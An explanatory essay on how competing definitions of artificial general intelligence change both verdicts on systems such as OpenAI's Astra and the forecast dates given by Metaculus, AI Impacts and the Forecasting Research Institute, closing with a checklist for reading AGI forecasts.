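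OpenAI's own tests are more relevant to its charter's definition of AGI. Business Standard divides that definition into breadth and autonomy, and argues that Astra made more progress on autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

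Those percentages can't show whether Astra outperforms people. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench would be impressive if office workers scored 35%, but poor if they scored 95%. Epoch AI found that even Astra's successor fell short of its standard for an employee, which is clearer evidence that Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition, though it comes from a single workplace.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

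When Marcus replied to Huang, he referred to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The bet concerns what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and humour, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, including about what the text only implies.
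3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
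8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight or more of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Four of the tasks are adapted from the five tests Marcus proposed earlier. The new list omits his cooking test, so a system no longer needs a body.

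Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The pass mark supports this criticism. Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and a system that could do only the other seven would fail. To pass, it has to match the most celebrated people in at least one field, which hardly anyone does. A system might therefore fail the test and still be as generally capable as most professionals, though one that passed would be very hard to dismiss.

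Astra's known results are relevant to two of the tasks. Its success on ARC-AGI-3 relates to learning new video games, although the ARC-AGI-3 games have simple grids and no time pressure, unlike many commercial games. Its reported work on the Navier–Stokes proof relates to converting proofs, but Marcus and Brundage require a system to handle arbitrary proofs from the literature. Some of the other tasks need human judges, since no program can score whether an obituary is engaging.

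### Scoring the definitions instead of the systems

Aguilera Briones proposes judging the definitions before the machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026, scores each type of definition as low, partial or high on five questions:

- *Testability.* Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
- *Generality.* Does it fix a broad range of fields in advance, or require a system to cope with conditions it wasn't prepared for?
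- *Autonomy.* Does it specify whether a system has to set its own goals? Either answer earns full marks, and only silence loses them.
- *Comparison.* Does it specify precisely which people or what standard the system has to match?
- *Stability.* Does the same rule give comparable results over time, without changes after the scores are known?

The definitions fall into families according to what they count as an achievement.

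| Family | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people | "Beats people at many tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Match with human abilities | AGI Score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
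| Efficient learning | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Refusal to define AGI | "The term has no single meaning" | Low | – | – | – | – |

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences between them. A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition. For example, OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and hasn't disclosed how it would decide to revise it.

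The paper then tests a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance family can support this claim, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The economic family can't settle it without evidence that AI is replacing workers across many jobs. Levels of AGI had rated the systems it covered as Emerging. The claim fails under both of the families with the highest scores. Part of its appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, but they require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, while the claim covers only "many" tasks.

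One person chose the families, assigned the scores and carried out the test, and the paper calls for independent raters to repeat it. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and includes a best score of 24% in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which later models far exceeded.

Efficient learning gets a high mark for testability because ARC-AGI is a concrete benchmark, but events since June make that mark look generous. Astra's near-perfect score on the latest version didn't settle whether the system is AGI. The benchmark's games test only exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, so they can rule out AGI but not confirm it.

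The scores also depend on what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones wanted definitions that allow a public verdict, because contracts and regulations may depend on one. A definition meant for early warning of danger could reasonably be looser, since a false alarm may do less harm than a missed threat. Researchers who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness than a court.

### Whether any definition can settle the question

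Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a precise definition can make it possible to answer whether AGI has arrived. If AGI means 100% on their AGI Score, people can look up a system's progress and argue about particular abilities. This is an improvement on simply claiming that AGI has arrived. But other people may not adopt the definition, and even its supporters may not stick to it. Forrester points out that Marcus helped to develop the AGI Score but used the ten tasks from his bet when he answered Huang.

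Others think current systems are too uneven for a yes-or-no answer. One Useful Thing, whose author calls such a system "Jagged AGI", gives examples from Fable 5.2. The model designed its own study of company registrations and found that they rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. The author thought the study was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but the paper was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. When he asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, its first version was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't detect the problem. The term "Jagged AGI" describes the model well, but an employer can't use it to work out which tasks are safe to hand over.

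LeCun also rejects the word "general" for people. After he said so on a podcast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun replied with a calculation about eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, or about 10^301,030, and 2^(10^301,030) possible rules for answering yes or no to every signal. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can embody at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different rules. Because that is a vanishingly small share of the possible rules, he concluded that people are extremely specialised.

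The calculation shows that people aren't universal. But almost all of those rules are random patterns that nobody would need to learn, and no definition of AGI in common use requires a system to learn them. LeCun's argument is a good reason to state which tasks "general" covers, but a machine can still be compared with people on those tasks.

In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north star" of AI research. They say the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who may want quite different things, and its vagueness lets them put off deciding what "general" should mean. They recommend more specific and varied goals, chosen with the help of people outside the field. Marcus also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of molecules.

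In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event. They expect no comparable moment for AI, because its economic effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it. Businesses and governments therefore couldn't work out what to do from an announcement of AGI.

Astra's launch mostly supports them. Brockman's words didn't affect either company's obligations, because Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their contract in April. OpenAI did restrict Astra's most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users, but it did so because it found that Astra was its first model to reach the level its safety framework calls Critical for cyberattacks. That threshold doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. Still, the earlier contract shows that AGI can become a milestone with real effects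 if people write it into their agreements.

Irving, who defends the term, replies that "AGI" may have become vague because AI has come closer to it. In 2010 the term was clear enough to distinguish what Goertzel and Legg wanted from a better chess program. Similarly, someone travelling from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know exactly where London begins until she reaches the outskirts, where the answer may depend on whether she goes by postcodes or by boroughs.

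This is a good answer to the charge that the term was always empty, but a weaker defence of using the term now, when people are arguing about borderline systems. It also assumes that everyone has the same goal. A developer who wants to automate office work might pay for training on thousands of office tasks, while one who wants efficient learning would try to make such training unnecessary. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would say that these goals were different from the start.

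### Which disagreements more testing could settle

Researchers could resolve many of the "not tested" verdicts on Astra by running more tests. Judges could give it ten new novels and ten new films. Researchers could teach it a skill and check two weeks later whether its built-in memory had retained the skill. They could also collect the missing human scores on AutomationBench. Marcus and ARC Prize disagree with the enthusiasts partly over a factual question, which is how well Astra's abilities carry over to messier work.

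Such tests would be more convincing if developers didn't know the tasks in advance and so couldn't train a model for them. *how to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge can design any experience for the AI and doesn't reveal it beforehand. However, a lenient judge and a harsh one could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Using several judges and giving a human candidate the same tasks would reduce this problem.

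Other disagreements are about what words like "AGI" and "intelligent" should mean, so even perfectly accurate tests wouldn't settle them. Suppose everyone agreed that a system could do 85% of cognitive tasks as well as a skilled adult, but forgot new skills within a week and couldn't drive. Agüera y Arcas would call it AGI, but Legg would not. LeCun could still cite its inability to drive as evidence against calling it superintelligent, and Feser would still deny that it was intelligent at all.

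Some disputes are partly about evidence and partly about definitions. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most of its games, while Bach objects that today's models have to read the whole internet first. Both can be right, and more experiments could measure how much of Astra's success depends on its training data. But people also come to the games with years of experience, so whether Astra's training should count against it depends on how one defines efficient learning.

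## How the definition changes the forecast date

Forecasts available in late 2026 give dates from 2027 to 2098 for a 50% chance of some form of human-level AI. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events. The effect of the definition is clearest when one person or group gives dates for two of these events.

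Shane Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at 50% by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects full AGI, which covers everything human minds can achieve, three to six years later. That would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. A journalist could report either date as Legg's forecast for "AGI". However, his 50% estimate applies only to minimal AGI, and he has not said that full AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 to 2034.

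A forecaster can also give separate dates for ability and use. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It then gives a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Medians can't strictly be added, but a definition that required deployment would move the median date from 2034 to around 2044.

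### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can enter a forecast and update it later. Its two main AGI questions have different criteria.

| | "Weakly general AI" (older wording) | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
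| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam-style questions from many fields |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours' play | Assemble a detailed model car, given suitable robotic hardware and instructions a person could read |
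| People who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

Both questions require a single system that can, for example, explain its exam answers, so developers can't pass by combining four specialised programs. A public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts is enough to settle either question.

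The easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Under that title, Metaculus listed the criteria in the left-hand column and called a system that met them an AGI. Anyone who quoted the forecast then gave a date for "AGI" that Metaculus now labels "weakly general AI".

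The harder question has changed too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. The March 2026 version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* omits that requirement. A system that averaged 92% but scored 60% in one subject would fail the first version and pass the second.

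The median forecasts have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

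The harder criteria therefore added between three and six years. But from July to October 2026, the forecast for the first general AI system moved earlier by nearly two years, so asking people a few months later can change the forecast almost as much as asking a different question.

In October, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI ranged from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. If this range is the middle half of the forecast, as is usual on the platform, forecasters put about a quarter of the probability on dates that had already passed. Forecasters can bet that a qualifying system already exists because the question resolves to the day when such a system was first publicly described, even if the judges rule later. Some of the forecasts may also be old ones that nobody updated.

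Adding medians from separate questions is unreliable. Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median in October was 28 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the general one. The general system must also include a robot, so in principle a superintelligence that existed only on computers could arrive first.

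Neither question matches the definitions of AGI in common use. All the tasks are fairly short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to run a month-long project. The older wording of the easier question could also exclude a language model trained on much of the internet, however good its mathematics, because it allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Some forecasters may ignore the criteria and use their own definition of AGI instead.

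### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and asks them about two milestones. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when “unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers”. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to “think feasibility, not adoption”. The second, full automation of labour, is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

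For Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered in 2023. The group's next survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had 1,580 usable responses. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
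|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, because occupations are made up of tasks. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, but researchers expect it decades afterwards. Legg and the Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, gave later dates for harder achievements.

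*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have understood it that way, but AI Impacts' definition refers to machines that "could be built", which concerns capability. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people continuing in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after AI surpasses them at every task, or may not have thought carefully. "Occupation" might also bring to mind responsibilities and relationships that "task" doesn't.

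Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in the definitions and the questions may contribute. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different participants, so respondents didn't necessarily contradict themselves. A reader who wants one date for "human-level AI" from this survey still has to choose between 2042 and 2098. That choice changes the date far more than the year of AI progress between the last two surveys, which moved the HLMI date by five years.

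The form of the question can also affect the forecast date. AI Impacts sometimes gives a probability and asks for the year ("When will the chance reach 50%?") and sometimes gives a year and asks for the probability ("How likely is it by 2045?"). Someone who answers "2045" to the first question should answer "50%" to the second, but people asked the second question might say 30%. Surveys that use different forms could therefore produce different dates even if their respondents hold the same views.

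The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses to the latest survey, and about 10% responded. Everyone invited had published in one of six leading venues in 2023. Researchers at the top AI companies are probably underrepresented, since their employers now publish less in those venues. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

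The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about a demanding form of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these requirements:

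- The system is commercially available.
- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- In each occupation, it can do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A system would not meet this definition if it beat top professionals in every office job except one, if its developer kept it for internal use, or if using it cost $600 for work a person would do for $100. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it can't rise over time as it could in Levels of AGI. The institute also gives a one-line version: AI that surpasses top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version leaves out the cost limit and the need to cover every occupation.

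The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. By a rough calculation, a person who held all the median expert's views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058. Saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel doesn't recognise it before 2100. The AI Impacts dates are instead conditional on science continuing without major disruption.

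The panel was also predicting its own future opinion. If 100 panelists each thought a system was 60% likely to qualify, all 100 might vote that it did. Or a majority might take years to accept a system that met every requirement. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter thanks the institute for revising its account of an earlier question, after critics objected that the account confused predictions about the panel's answers with predictions about the event.

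The same panel expected a narrower achievement 20 years before its conditional date for AGI. The median expert predicted that by 2030, AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Even 2030 may be too late, because progress has been faster than the experts predicted. They expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could complete at this success rate would take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

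### Who was asked, and when

On the eight-hour software question, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the general public. All three groups used the same definition, so the nine-year spread came from differences between the groups. A careful definition also does not remove disagreement between experts or each expert's own uncertainty. An earlier paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that these two sources each accounted for about half the variation in the experts' forecasts.

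Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, points out that someone can publish papers by specialising in one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

Surveys often differ in both their participants and their definitions, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI" among the participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise. It defines HLMI as AI that beats people at every cognitive task, with no requirements for physical tasks or cost. The 12-year difference from the AI Impacts date could come from the easier definition, participants' greater optimism about AI progress, or both.

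A Cybernews poll from October 2026 has the same difficulty. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was three to five years, much sooner than the 2050 given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. "A wide range" is far easier to satisfy than "every occupation", but the poll was also small, had different respondents and took place five months later, which could also help explain the gap.

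Forecast dates can also change by many years while the definition stays the same. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020, then moved to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. The question was still open after January 2026, and by October the median was September 2027.

The median forecast can change even when no forecaster has changed their mind. Suppose 10 forecasters say 2030 and 11 say 2040, so the median is 2040. If two of the second group leave, the median drops to 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

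### A checklist for reading an AGI date

- **What has to happen?** Find the full criteria, including any robots, cost limits or required occupations. The title or abbreviation isn't enough.
- **Is the date for ability or use?** Some forecasters estimate the delay between the two separately.
- **What does the year stand for?** It could be a 10% date, a median or the average of many guesses. A few very late guesses can pull an average well past the median.
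- **What does the forecast assume?** If the date applies only if AGI arrives at all, look for the chance that it doesn't.
- **Who decides that it has happened?** A benchmark result, a developer's statement and a vote by experts could come years apart.
- **Who answered, and when?** Use the date of the answers instead of the date of publication, and check whether the same people answered last time.
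- **How was the question worded?** If possible, compare it with another question put to the same group.
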